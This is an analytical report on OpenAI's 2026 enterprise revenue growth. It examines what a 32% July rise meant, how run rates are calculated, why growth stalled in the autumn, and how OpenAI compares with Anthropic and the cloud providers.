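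Independent studies have found productivity gains in some jobs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers at a company that gradually introduced an assistant built on an OpenAI model, so they could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

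Gains across whole companies are harder to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Workers may also misjudge the time they save. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster.

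All three studies used models far weaker than those OpenAI sells now, and the first two examined assistants that give advice rather than agents that do the work, so current returns could be much higher. Even a small return would cover the price of a seat plan. An employee who costs $50 an hour would need to save 24 minutes a month to cover a $20 monthly subscription, provided the employer gets something useful out of that time.

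Agents are harder to justify because their cost rises with use. An agent that costs $2,000 a month in tokens has to save 40 hours of the same employee's time, about a quarter of a full-time job. An employer can test this by giving agents to some teams a few months before others and comparing how much work each team finishes, what that work costs and how many mistakes need fixing.

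## What does 32% growth in one month mean?

Friar's 32% almost certainly refers to the revenue OpenAI gets from business customers, not the number of those customers. It probably means the enterprise run rate rose from about $17 billion in June to about $22 billion in July, but OpenAI hasn't published either number. Enterprise revenue had grown much more slowly in the first half of the year, so July's growth was not typical.

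### Revenue or customers?

The figure became public on 13 August, the day before the shareholder meeting. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026), citing the New York Times newsletter DealBook, reported that annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% in July, "driven largely by big enterprises". Brockman used the same figure that week. 中财网's *OpenAI一年内两换营收官 收入环比增超20%* (2026) describes it as growth in revenue from enterprise customers, while 财闻's *ARR或飙至400亿美元，OpenAI营收翻倍，企业业务成为增长核心引擎* (2026) describes it as growth in the enterprise division's annualised revenue.

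The confusion comes from accounts of the shareholder meeting, such as The Next Web's ambiguous "business customers up 32%". IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), relaying CNBC's description of the slides, reports that consumer revenue rose 20% and enterprise customers grew 32%. It also applies the 20% to the consumer business instead of the whole company.

The 20% figure can't be consumer revenue growth if enterprise revenue rose 32%. The two businesses were about the same size in June, so those rates would have raised total revenue by about 26%, but Friar put total growth at 20% and Brockman put it at a little over 20%.

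A 32% rise in the number of customers is also unlikely. OpenAI had more than two million business customers in mid-August, twice as many as a year before, or about 6% growth a month on average. If the number had jumped 32% in July, OpenAI would have gained nearly half a million businesses that month, about as many as in the previous eleven months combined. Axios' detail about big enterprises is another reason for doubt, because a large company can add a lot of revenue but is still one customer. "Business customers up 32%" is probably short for "revenue from business customers up 32%", which is how Hu reported Friar's remark in September.

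### June and July in dollars

The dollar figures below are estimates based on what OpenAI's executives and unnamed sources have said. OpenAI has not confirmed them.

1. PYMNTS put the run rate at just over $40 billion in mid-August. If it was $40 billion in July, after growing 20%, it was $33.3 billion in June.
2. Friar said that enterprise and consumer revenue were roughly equal by the middle of the year. Half of June's run rate is $16.7 billion.
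3. Growth of 32% takes enterprise to $22 billion in July, or 55% of the total.
4. That leaves $18 billion for everything else, mainly consumer subscriptions and advertising. It was $16.7 billion in June, so it grew by 8%.

"Roughly equal" leaves some room, and the result depends on enterprise's exact share in June:

| Enterprise share in June | Enterprise run rate, June to July | Growth of everything else | Enterprise share in July |
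|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $15.0 billion to $19.8 billion | 10% | 49.5% |
| 50% | $16.7 billion to $22.0 billion | 8% | 55% |
| 55% | $18.3 billion to $24.2 billion | 5% | 60.5% |
| 62.5% | $20.8 billion to $27.5 billion | 0% | 69% |

The last row shows the upper limit on enterprise's share of June revenue. If that share had been above 62.5%, the rest of the business would have shrunk in July, but 杨 reports Friar saying that consumer revenue was growing well.

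The first row puts enterprise revenue at $19.8 billion in July, which would leave $20.2 billion for everything else. That looks too low for enterprise, because Friar told shareholders that it had overtaken consumer revenue. But nearly $1 billion of the remainder was probably advertising. If she left that out, the row could still be right, because consumer subscriptions would be slightly smaller than enterprise revenue.

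The growth rates and shares in the table don't depend on the $40 billion figure for July's run rate, but they are sensitive to rounding. If total revenue grew by 22% and enterprise was half of it in June, everything else grew by 12%, not 8%.

By the same method, enterprise revenue grew roughly two and a half times as fast in July as it had in an average month earlier in the year. At the end of 2025, enterprise made up 40% of a run rate of about $20 billion, or $8 billion. It grew by an average of 13% a month to reach $16.7 billion in June. The rest of the business grew from $12 billion to $16.7 billion over the same six months, or about 6% a month, and slightly faster than that in July. Since the consumer business didn't slow down, enterprise gained share that month because its own growth sped up.

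One later report doesn't fit the June estimate of $33 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that the run rate was close to $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. That implies a starting point of about $41 billion. Mills's sources may have counted from July's figure or used a different method.

### Why a run rate can jump

OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Companies may calculate theirs by scaling up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

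The company has been more open about what it counts. In June 2025, when the figure was $10 billion, a spokesperson said it included consumer products, business products and the API. It excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to a news report that Willison quotes. OpenAI may have changed the definition since then, for example to include advertising, which it hadn't started selling at the time.

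A company that sells both subscriptions and metered use could calculate its run rate by taking a year's payments for active subscriptions and adding recent revenue from metered use, scaled up to a year. If OpenAI does something like this, the subscription part should change fairly slowly, but the metered part can jump.

Suppose a software company pays OpenAI $30,000 a month for seats and normally uses $1,000 worth of tokens a day. In the last week of July, it sets agents to work on rewriting an old program, and its token bill rises to $3,000 a day. The growth in its run rate depends on which period OpenAI scales up:

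| Metered use scaled up from | June run rate | July run rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole month | $720,000 | $900,000 | 25% |
| The last week | $724,000 | $1,452,000 | 101% |

If the rewrite ends on 31 July and the company returns to its earlier spending pattern, it will spend about $725,000 over the following year, an amount that could not have been predicted from either July figure.

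With two million customers, many of these jumps should cancel out, but some causes affect many customers at once. June 2026 had 21 working days in the United States and July had 22, so a business that uses the API only on working days would have used nearly 5% more in July even if its daily use stayed the same. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July, and customers who tried it on a large job that month may not have had another such job in August.

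A few very large customers can also move the total. Growth from $16.7 billion to $22 billion a year is about $440 million more a month. One customer overspending on the scale of the accidental half-billion-dollar Claude bill would have accounted for the whole increase.

Actual sales provide a check on the run rate. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. Third-quarter sales of $10 billion average $3.33 billion a month, which matches a run rate of $40 billion.

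This casts doubt on the $40 billion figure. If OpenAI sold $3.33 billion in July, its sales in August and September must have averaged the same amount, with no growth. Yet OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled during the quarter. Monthly sales of $3 billion, $3.3 billion and $3.7 billion would fit the $10 billion total better, and would put July's run rate at $36 billion.

The gap may exist because OpenAI based the $40 billion on the last days of July or on early August, when sales were higher than July's average. Or its run rate may include money that it doesn't book as revenue, such as a partner's share of a sale. In either case, dividing $40 billion by 12 will probably overestimate what OpenAI earned in July.

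### Did July beat the whole second quarter?

According to Quartz, Friar told a staff meeting on 29 July that July's annualised revenue had exceeded the second quarter's total, then added, "And Q2 was no slouch". The claim would be trivial if she meant the quarter's actual sales.

财联社's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”* (2026) instead reports that Friar compared July's pace with the second quarter's annualised revenue. The quarter's sales of $6.7 billion come to about $27 billion a year, well below July's annualised pace of $40 billion. The comparison shows growth but is unimpressive, because almost any steadily growing company could make it.

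The likelier reading is that OpenAI added more to its run rate in July than in the whole second quarter, and 赵 favours it in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*. It also fits Friar's remark about the second quarter, since adding more in one month than in three good ones would be worth telling the staff.

The claim is plausible on the estimates above. July added about $6.7 billion to the run rate. The second quarter added less than that only if the run rate was already above $26.7 billion at the end of March. 赵 notes a report from The Information that it had passed $25 billion at some point that month. OpenAI had added at least $5 billion since the end of December, so it could have added another $1.7 billion by the end of March, particularly if the report came early in the month.

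赵's own numbers turned out to be much too high. 赵 has OpenAI's run rate growing from $25 billion to $42 billion in the second quarter and approaching $60 billion by the end of July. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources put it at just over $40 billion, according to 鲍 in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*. If it had been $42 billion at the end of June, it would have fallen slightly in July instead of rising 20%.

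### What if every month were like July?

If OpenAI's enterprise run rate grew 32% every month for a year, it would increase about 28-fold (1.32¹² ≈ 28), from $22 billion in July 2026 to about $616 billion in July 2027.

If the whole company's run rate grew at 20% a month, it would rise about ninefold to $357 billion. Enterprise revenue would then be larger than the total that includes it, which is impossible. On these figures, enterprise would overtake the total in February 2027, so the two growth rates can't both continue for long. Either enterprise growth has to slow, or the company's overall growth has to speed up as enterprise becomes a larger part of it.

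Overall growth later fell below 20% a month. Four more months at 20% would have taken the run rate to $83 billion by the end of November. Forlini notes that the Wall Street Journal's sources put it at roughly $50 billion at that point.

Growth over six months is a better measure than growth over one, because a single launch or an extra working day affects it less. If enterprise revenue went from $8 billion at the end of 2025 to $22 billion in July, it grew by an average of about 16% a month over seven months, including July's jump. That is extremely fast for a business of this size, but at 16% a month revenue would grow about sixfold in a year, compared with 28-fold at 32%.

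### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

An investor would need several more facts to judge how good July was:

- **The amount in dollars, and what counts as enterprise.** A freelance programmer who pays $20 a month and uses Codex for work could count as a consumer or a business. If OpenAI had moved $1 billion of annualised revenue from consumer to enterprise in July, the growth in enterprise revenue without that change would have been 26%.
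- **The length of contracts.** A customer who has committed to spend $1 million a year for three years and one who can leave tomorrow may add the same amount to the run rate, but the first is worth much more to OpenAI.
- **Discounts.** If a company gets its first six months at half price, OpenAI could count either what it pays now or what it will pay later. A month with many new contracts would look much better under the second method.
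- **Lost customers.** Revenue can rise 32% because existing customers stay and spend more, or because OpenAI gains 45% and loses 13%. In the second case, OpenAI would have to replace a lot of revenue every month just to stay the same size.
- **Revenue by industry.** OpenAI's main products for the three industries weren't yet on full sale in July. Banks, drug companies and chip designers may have bought more of its general products that month, but without a breakdown by industry, the 32% can't be used as evidence that the company's focus on those sectors is working.

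## What drove OpenAI's enterprise growth in 2026, and did it last?

OpenAI's run rate grew from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to almost $50 billion at the end of September 2026, mostly from sales to businesses. It then barely changed in October and November, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Coding tools and the models released from July onwards probably contributed the most to the growth. Products for chip design, life sciences and finance contributed very little.

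### The year in order

| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Enterprise share | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about $20 billion | 40% | Friar |
| March and early April | more than $25 billion | more than 40% | The Information's sources for the run rate, Dresser for the share |
| End of June | $29 billion to $33 billion (estimate) | roughly half | Friar for the share |
| 14 August | about $40 billion | more than half | Bloomberg's sources for the run rate, Friar for the share |
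| End of September | almost $50 billion | 59% to 67% (estimate) | Unnamed sources for the run rate |
| End of November | about $50 billion | not reported | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources |

Enterprise revenue overtook consumer revenue about four months ahead of plan. According to IT之家, Friar told shareholders on 14 August that most of the company's revenue now came from enterprise customers.

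Most of the acceleration happened in the third quarter. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, reports that sales rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. Sales then rose nearly 50%, to $10 billion, in the third quarter.

The August and September run rates may not be directly comparable. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that August's $40 billion included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure cloud customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies changed their agreement.

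### Where the $70 billion figure came from

In *Scoop*, Mills reported a run rate of almost $70 billion, which other outlets repeated, but on 8 October the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. Reuters confirmed through its own source that OpenAI had given investors the lower figure (*OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL).

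The explanations for the missing $20 billion conflict:

- Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, describes the higher figure as an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic counts its own. Anthropic includes the customer's whole payment when a cloud company sells its models, whereas OpenAI includes only its share of some such sales.
- The Information traced the figure to one investor's estimate, which followed a statement by Friar that the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September.
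- Reuters reported that OpenAI had itself indicated the figure at an investor event, but a CNN source said it did not come from OpenAI.

The investor could have reached the number by mistakenly adding 70% to August's $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. Friar was measuring growth from June, when the run rate was lower. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Anthropic's accounting method could give a similar total if partners were selling about $20 billion a year of OpenAI's models and OpenAI didn't count those sales.

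Friar's 70% also gives a new estimate for June. If the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. Working back from $40 billion in July gives $33 billion, but the lower estimate fits the other evidence better:

- **Second-quarter sales:** A run rate of $33 billion means sales of about $2.8 billion in June. That leaves less than $2 billion each for April and May, so sales would have had to jump by about 40% in June. A run rate of $29 billion needs a much smaller jump.
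- **Third-quarter sales:** Growth of 20% from $29 billion puts July at about $35 billion, close to the $36 billion that the quarter's sales suggest.
- **The mid-August figure:** A headline of 20 August, linked from 杨's article, has Friar telling staff that the run rate had grown 35% so far that quarter. Growth of 35% from $29 billion gives about $40 billion.

The $40 billion figure was therefore probably about right for mid-August but too high for July. On this basis, July's 32% growth took the enterprise run rate from about $15 billion to about $19 billion.

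The day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, mostly through enterprise growth. To get there, the run rate would have had to grow about 12% a month from October to December.

### Did enterprise revenue double in the third quarter?

OpenAI told Forlini in its reply that its enterprise run rate had doubled. The estimates below are a check on that claim using both possible totals for June, on the assumption that enterprise was half of revenue at the time. They are not OpenAI's figures.

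| Total run rate in June | Enterprise, June to September | Everything else, June to September | Enterprise share in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion to $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion to $16.7 billion | 67% |
| $29.4 billion | $14.7 billion to $29.4 billion | $14.7 billion to $20.6 billion | 59% |

If June's run rate was $33.3 billion, enterprise accounts for the whole rise to $50 billion, and combined revenue from consumer subscriptions and advertising didn't grow. That is hard to believe, because advertising was expanding and Friar said in September that consumer revenue was growing well. With the lower June total, enterprise revenue could have doubled while other revenue grew by 40%, so OpenAI's claim is plausible.

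Mills's sources said in *Scoop* that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, which is harder to accept. OpenAI's total run rate was $6 billion at the end of 2024, and its consumer run rate was about $12 billion a year later, so the consumer business added at least $6 billion in 2025. Even the lower June total leaves slightly less than $6 billion of third-quarter growth for consumer subscriptions and advertising combined. The same sources gave the $70 billion total, so this claim may share its error.

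If the enterprise run rate grew 32% in July and doubled over the quarter, it grew by an average of about 23% a month in August and September, which was slower than in July but still very fast.

However, OpenAI's reply doesn't address the reported stall. The third quarter ended on 30 September, and the Journal's sources were describing October and November.

### What drove the rise

Executives, journalists and insiders have offered several explanations for the rise and the stall, but few come with data:

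| Explanation | Who gave it | Published data |
|---|---|---|
| **For the rise** | | |
| GPT-5.6 | Friar and board chair Bret Taylor, speaking to staff in July | None on revenue |
| Codex | Friar and Taylor | OpenAI's counts of users and tokens |
| ChatGPT Work | Friar and Taylor | None |
| Lower prices | Friar | Luna's usage, from OpenAI and OpenCode |
| **For the stall** | | |
| GPT-6.2's poor reception | The Journal's unnamed sources | Testers' reviews, but no sales figures |
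| Competition from new models | Forlini | OpenRouter's usage figures for Google's Neon |
| Customers not raising their spending | The Journal's unnamed sources | None |

Among the possible drivers of enterprise growth, the evidence is strongest for Codex. Dresser wrote in April that it had grown more than fivefold since the start of the year. By June it accounted for more of enterprise customers' output tokens than ChatGPT did. But Codex was already growing quickly in the spring, when OpenAI's total sales rose only 18% in a quarter, so its popularity alone doesn't explain why revenue growth accelerated in July.

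GPT-5.6 better explains the timing because it came out that month and customers could use it in both Codex and ChatGPT Work. Wheatley reports that OpenAI told investors growth had sped up since the launch but gave no figures at the time. Third-quarter sales later supported the claim, but they don't separate the effect of the new models from that of ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI was promoting at the same time.

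OpenAI may also have won customers from Anthropic. Taylor told staff that some heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had "ended up with a very high bill" and started looking for an alternative, according to Quartz. Friar told shareholders in August that businesses had moved from "tokenmaxxing" (letting staff use as many tokens as they liked) to watching what they got for the money. She added that OpenAI's newest model was 54% more efficient at coding tasks done by agents, The Next Web reported.

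Greater efficiency attracts customers but can also reduce what each of them pays. If a task takes 54% fewer tokens at the same price per token, a customer has to run more than twice as many tasks before OpenAI earns more. Price cuts have the same effect. The Luna price cut came too late to explain July's results. It may have brought in businesses that later bought more expensive products, but OpenAI has published no evidence of that.

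GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September, can explain only the later part of the growth, because Friar's figures suggest that about half of the quarter's increase in run rate had come by 20 August.

The growth came more from higher spending per customer than from new customers. In mid-2025, enterprise made up roughly $3 billion of OpenAI's run rate of about $10 billion. By August 2026, the enterprise run rate was at least $20 billion, nearly seven times as much. OpenAI had only twice as many business customers as a year before, so the average business was spending about three times as much. Axios' report that big enterprises drove July's growth fits this.

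Advertising and subscriptions also contributed to OpenAI's faster growth, alongside coding tools, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). Neither advertising nor subscriptions seems to have grown as fast as enterprise sales.

Faster growth didn't bring OpenAI closer to a profit. SiliconANGLE reported an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported a loss of $13.5 billion in the third.

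### Why growth stopped in October

The Journal's sources put the run rate at the end of November about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) attributes the 20% figure to only one of those sources. The figure is credible because it matches the forecast OpenAI had given investors. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put the run rate at about $62.5 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% below that. From $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow 40% in December alone to reach $70 billion on time.

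"Almost $50 billion" in September and "roughly $50 billion" in November are consistent with a little growth, such as a 5% increase from $48.5 billion to $51 billion. Advertising probably accounts for some of any increase. 박 reports that advertising's run rate had reached $3 billion by early December, up from nearly $1 billion in mid-August. If $1 billion of that rise came after September and the total stayed at $50 billion, revenue from subscriptions and business customers fell by $1 billion.

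GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October, but it may explain why OpenAI missed its target so badly if the company was counting on another jump in spending like July's. Neon didn't appear until the second half of November, and Amazon's Ergo came out in December, after the two flat months.

The remaining explanation, that customers didn't raise their spending, mostly restates the problem. According to 박, individuals and businesses both spent less than OpenAI had expected. The shortfall matters more because OpenAI's growth had come from existing customers spending more, and signing up new businesses at the usual rate wouldn't make up the difference.

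Price cuts are one possible reason revenue stalled in October. After OpenAI cut the price of Sol in September, a job with ten input tokens for every output token cost 25% less, so usage of Sol would have had to rise by a third to bring in the same revenue. OpenAI's revenue could therefore have stalled even as customers used its models more.

September's figure may also have been unusually high. Landymore, summarising the Journal, writes that OpenAI's run rate includes a projection from recent use. Customers trying GPT-6 Astra on large jobs in September would have raised that rate temporarily. The last week of November included Thanksgiving, when American offices use less software, so a run rate based on that week would be too low. However, OpenAI's forecast should have allowed for the holiday.

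Customers who watch their costs are also harder to keep, because a company that left Claude Code over a high bill can leave Codex for the same reason. OpenAI hasn't published figures on usage, average prices or lost customers for October and November, so outsiders can't tell which of these causes mattered most.

OpenAI could report a strong fourth quarter even if its monthly sales didn't grow after September, because it would keep the gains it had already made. If sales continue at $50 billion a year, they will come to $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Sales for all of 2026 would be about $35 billion, compared with the $13.07 billion that Quartz reports for 2025.

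### How much came from chip design, life sciences and finance?

No public breakdown of OpenAI's revenue by industry appears to exist. Its specialised products can't have contributed much to the growth in enterprise revenue, because none of the main ones was generally available until the last three weeks of the third quarter.

Banks, drug companies and chip designers were also buying OpenAI's general products. BBVA's 120,000 accounts, for example, would bring in about $29 million a year at $20 a month, the price of an individual Plus subscription. It would take more than 500 rollouts of that size to explain the third quarter's rise of roughly $15 billion in the enterprise run rate.

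Coding agents can bring in more money from fewer people. If a bank had 10,000 programmers who each used $500 worth of tokens a month, it would pay OpenAI $60 million a year, about twice as much as BBVA's accounts would cost. OpenAI could count that money as finance revenue, because the customer is a bank, or as coding revenue, because the product is Codex. A large figure for "financial services" in a future prospectus might therefore be a poor measure of demand for its finance product.

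Coding was probably the type of work that contributed most to enterprise growth. Codex's share of output tokens suggests this, although it excludes the API and tokens don't translate directly into dollars. Most of the companies that Dresser named as Codex customers in April, including GitHub and Notion, make software. Another large customer, Cursor, sells its own coding tool. General office work probably came second, through ChatGPT seats and ChatGPT Work, and the specialised industry products probably contributed far less.

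Finance probably brought in the most revenue of the three industries, since banks and insurers employ so many programmers and office workers. Dresser named Goldman Sachs and State Farm as new customers and Thermo Fisher as a growing one, but she didn't name a chip designer. Chip design is probably the smallest of the three because it has relatively few companies and engineers. Even if GPT-Synopsys eventually earned OpenAI $600 million a year, that would be only about 4% of what the enterprise business added to its run rate in the third quarter.

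## How does OpenAI's growth compare with its rivals'?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026 and was about 70% higher in the third. OpenAI's enterprise revenue probably grew faster than Anthropic's over the summer, but from a much smaller base and at a far greater cost. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

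### The two companies side by side

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because the company published them in its filing for a stock market listing, and investors can sue if they are wrong. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these interim accounts are unaudited. OpenAI gave its figures to investors, and the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported them.

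| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth, first to second quarter | 18% | 144% |
| Growth, second to third quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating result, second quarter | loss of $12.3 billion | profit of $974 million |
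| Operating result, third quarter | loss of $13.5 billion | loss of $567 million |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | about $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| Run rate, end of September | almost $50 billion | about $71 billion (estimate) |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (end of October) |

Anthropic's quarterly results come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, except for first-quarter revenue, which Fortune (2026) took from documents that Bloomberg had seen. Ehsan (2026) calculated the September run rate in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

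Anthropic overtook OpenAI because its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter while OpenAI's grew 18%. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, coding agents became good enough to set off a burst of spending. It compares this to the period after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue jumped but its growth slowed after about a year.

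The two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, but by then Anthropic's growth was slowing and OpenAI's was speeding up. Quarterly growth compares one three-month average with another, so the third-quarter rates partly reflect growth in the spring. From the end of July to the end of September, Anthropic's run rate rose about 9%, from $65 billion to $71 billion, while OpenAI's rose about 40%, from roughly $35 billion to almost $50 billion.

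The pattern reversed in October, when Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% and OpenAI's barely moved. Part of Anthropic's jump may be due to an extra working day in the period it measured. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered use by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The 28 days to 30 September included Labor Day, which left 19 working days in the United States. The 28 days to 31 October had 20, if we count Columbus Day, when many American offices stay open. Customers who use Claude only at work would have used about 5% more in the October window even if their daily use hadn't changed.

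Price cuts slowed revenue growth at both companies. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan. That is only about 3.5% of the third quarter's revenue. OpenAI hasn't published a similar figure, but it cut the price of Luna by 80% during the quarter.

### How fast did Anthropic grow in July?

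Friar's 32% covers OpenAI's enterprise revenue from June to July. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a run rate for June, but its other figures allow an estimate:

1. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion is equivalent to an average run rate of about $46 billion. The run rates for April, May and June should therefore add up to about $139 billion.
2. May's was about $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*.
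3. The run rate at the end of March was about $30 billion. Steady growth from there to $47 billion would put April at about $38 billion.
4. That leaves about $54 billion for June.
5. You and Bye put the run rate at $65 billion by the end of July, which is growth of about 20%.

The result is sensitive to the April figure. July's growth was 15% if that figure was $35 billion and 26% if it was $40 billion.

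The best estimate for Anthropic's growth in July is therefore about 20%, the same as the figure Friar gave for the whole of OpenAI. PitchBook (2026) estimates that 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise customers. Its enterprise revenue would have grown by about 20% if all its revenue grew at the same pace, or by about 25% if the rest didn't grow at all. OpenAI's enterprise growth of 32% was probably faster in either case.

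Anthropic still added more enterprise revenue than OpenAI in dollar terms. If enterprise customers account for 80% of Anthropic's revenue, its enterprise run rate rose by about $9 billion in July, from $43 billion to $52 billion. OpenAI's rose by between $4 billion and $5 billion, from about $15 billion.

OpenAI's growth then caught up with Anthropic's in dollar terms. If OpenAI's enterprise run rate doubled over the third quarter, as the company claims, it added about $15 billion, while Anthropic's rose by about $14 billion. These amounts are too rough to show which company added more, but they suggest that Anthropic's lead in enterprise revenue stopped widening during the summer. At the end of September, Anthropic's enterprise run rate was still about twice OpenAI's.

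### When a cloud provider sells the model

Both companies sell some of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, but they count the money differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model, and the provider keeps $80 for its computers and its commission:

| | Gross revenue | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the AI company reports | $100 | $20 |
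| Cost it reports for the provider's share | $80 | none |
| What it has left | $20 | $20 |

The AI company earns the same $20 either way, but its reported revenue is five times as large if it uses the gross figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that Anthropic books the whole payment as revenue and lists the provider's share under sales and marketing costs. OpenAI booked only its 20% share of sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The provider's $80 in the example matches that arrangement, but Anthropic's partners may keep a different share. Semafor notes that the percentages vary between partnerships, which makes the two companies' revenue hard to convert to the same basis.

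Accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, which controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent for someone else. In *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, for example, Amazon sends the bill but Anthropic is the seller, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI recently made a similar arrangement with Amazon, so it may report more of its revenue gross in future.

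OpenAI's method was not always the more cautious one, either. When The Decoder wrote about it, OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reporting revenue without subtracting that payment.

Two published estimates show how much the difference matters. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that reporting net revenue would reduce its total by 6% to 10%. The reduction is small probably because it removes only the providers' commissions, since Anthropic would have to pay for computing under either method. Semafor's source estimated that reporting gross revenue would add up to $8 billion a year to OpenAI's run rate, or up to $2 billion a quarter. Applying these estimates to the third quarter gives:

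| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Both net | $10.0 billion | $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion |
| Both gross | up to $12.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic is ahead by every method, and it is also ahead in the second quarter after the same adjustments. Its third-quarter revenue would have to be 41% lower to match OpenAI's.

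Mills reported a $70 billion run rate for OpenAI in September, which would have put it almost level with Anthropic's $71 billion. An investor's mistaken estimate seems a more likely explanation for the extra $20 billion than accounting does. For accounting to explain it, OpenAI's uncounted partner sales would have to be two and a half times the highest estimate from Semafor's source.

The choice of method affects growth rates much less. If cloud providers handle the same share of sales every quarter, gross and net revenue grow at the same rate. Gross revenue grows faster only if that share rises.

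### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The large cloud companies publish audited annual accounts, but none of them reports its AI revenue in a form that matches OpenAI's. The closest available figures are for their cloud businesses, here compared with the third quarter of 2025:

| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | almost 200% |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | more than 1,100% |
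| Google Cloud | about $31 billion (estimate) | 103% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46 billion | 39% |

The growth rates for Google and Amazon come from Ehsan, and OpenAI's comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The estimate for Google starts from the $15.2 billion its cloud business earned in the third quarter of 2025.

AWS has the lowest growth rate, but it added about $13 billion to its quarterly revenue in a year, roughly twice as much as OpenAI. A company as large as AWS can't easily triple its revenue, so comparing percentages alone makes the younger companies look more dominant than they are.

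Microsoft has published AI figures only irregularly. In January 2025 it put the run rate of its AI business at $13 billion, and that July it disclosed more than $75 billion of annual revenue for Azure. Both figures are too old to compare with OpenAI's results for late 2026. The broader "Microsoft Cloud" figure combines Azure with office software and most of LinkedIn, as The Information explains. Google Cloud's figure also includes office software, which companies were buying long before it had AI features.

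Cloud segment revenue can also leave out some revenue from AI. If Gemini improves Google's search results and people click on more ads, Google reports that money under search.

Adding the companies' revenues together would count some money more than once. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 for Claude, and Anthropic pays Google $40 for computing, the two companies report $140 of revenue, although the customer spent only $100. Google and Amazon also own large stakes in Anthropic. Ehsan points out that Anthropic spends part of the money they invest on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, so some of the demand for those services may depend on the investors' money.

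The consultancy and newsletter Exponential View has tried to remove the double counting. You and Bye cite its estimate that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June. OpenAI and Anthropic together made up about half of that, roughly $85 billion, on the estimates above. Much of the rest presumably belongs to the large technology companies.

### The Chinese laboratories

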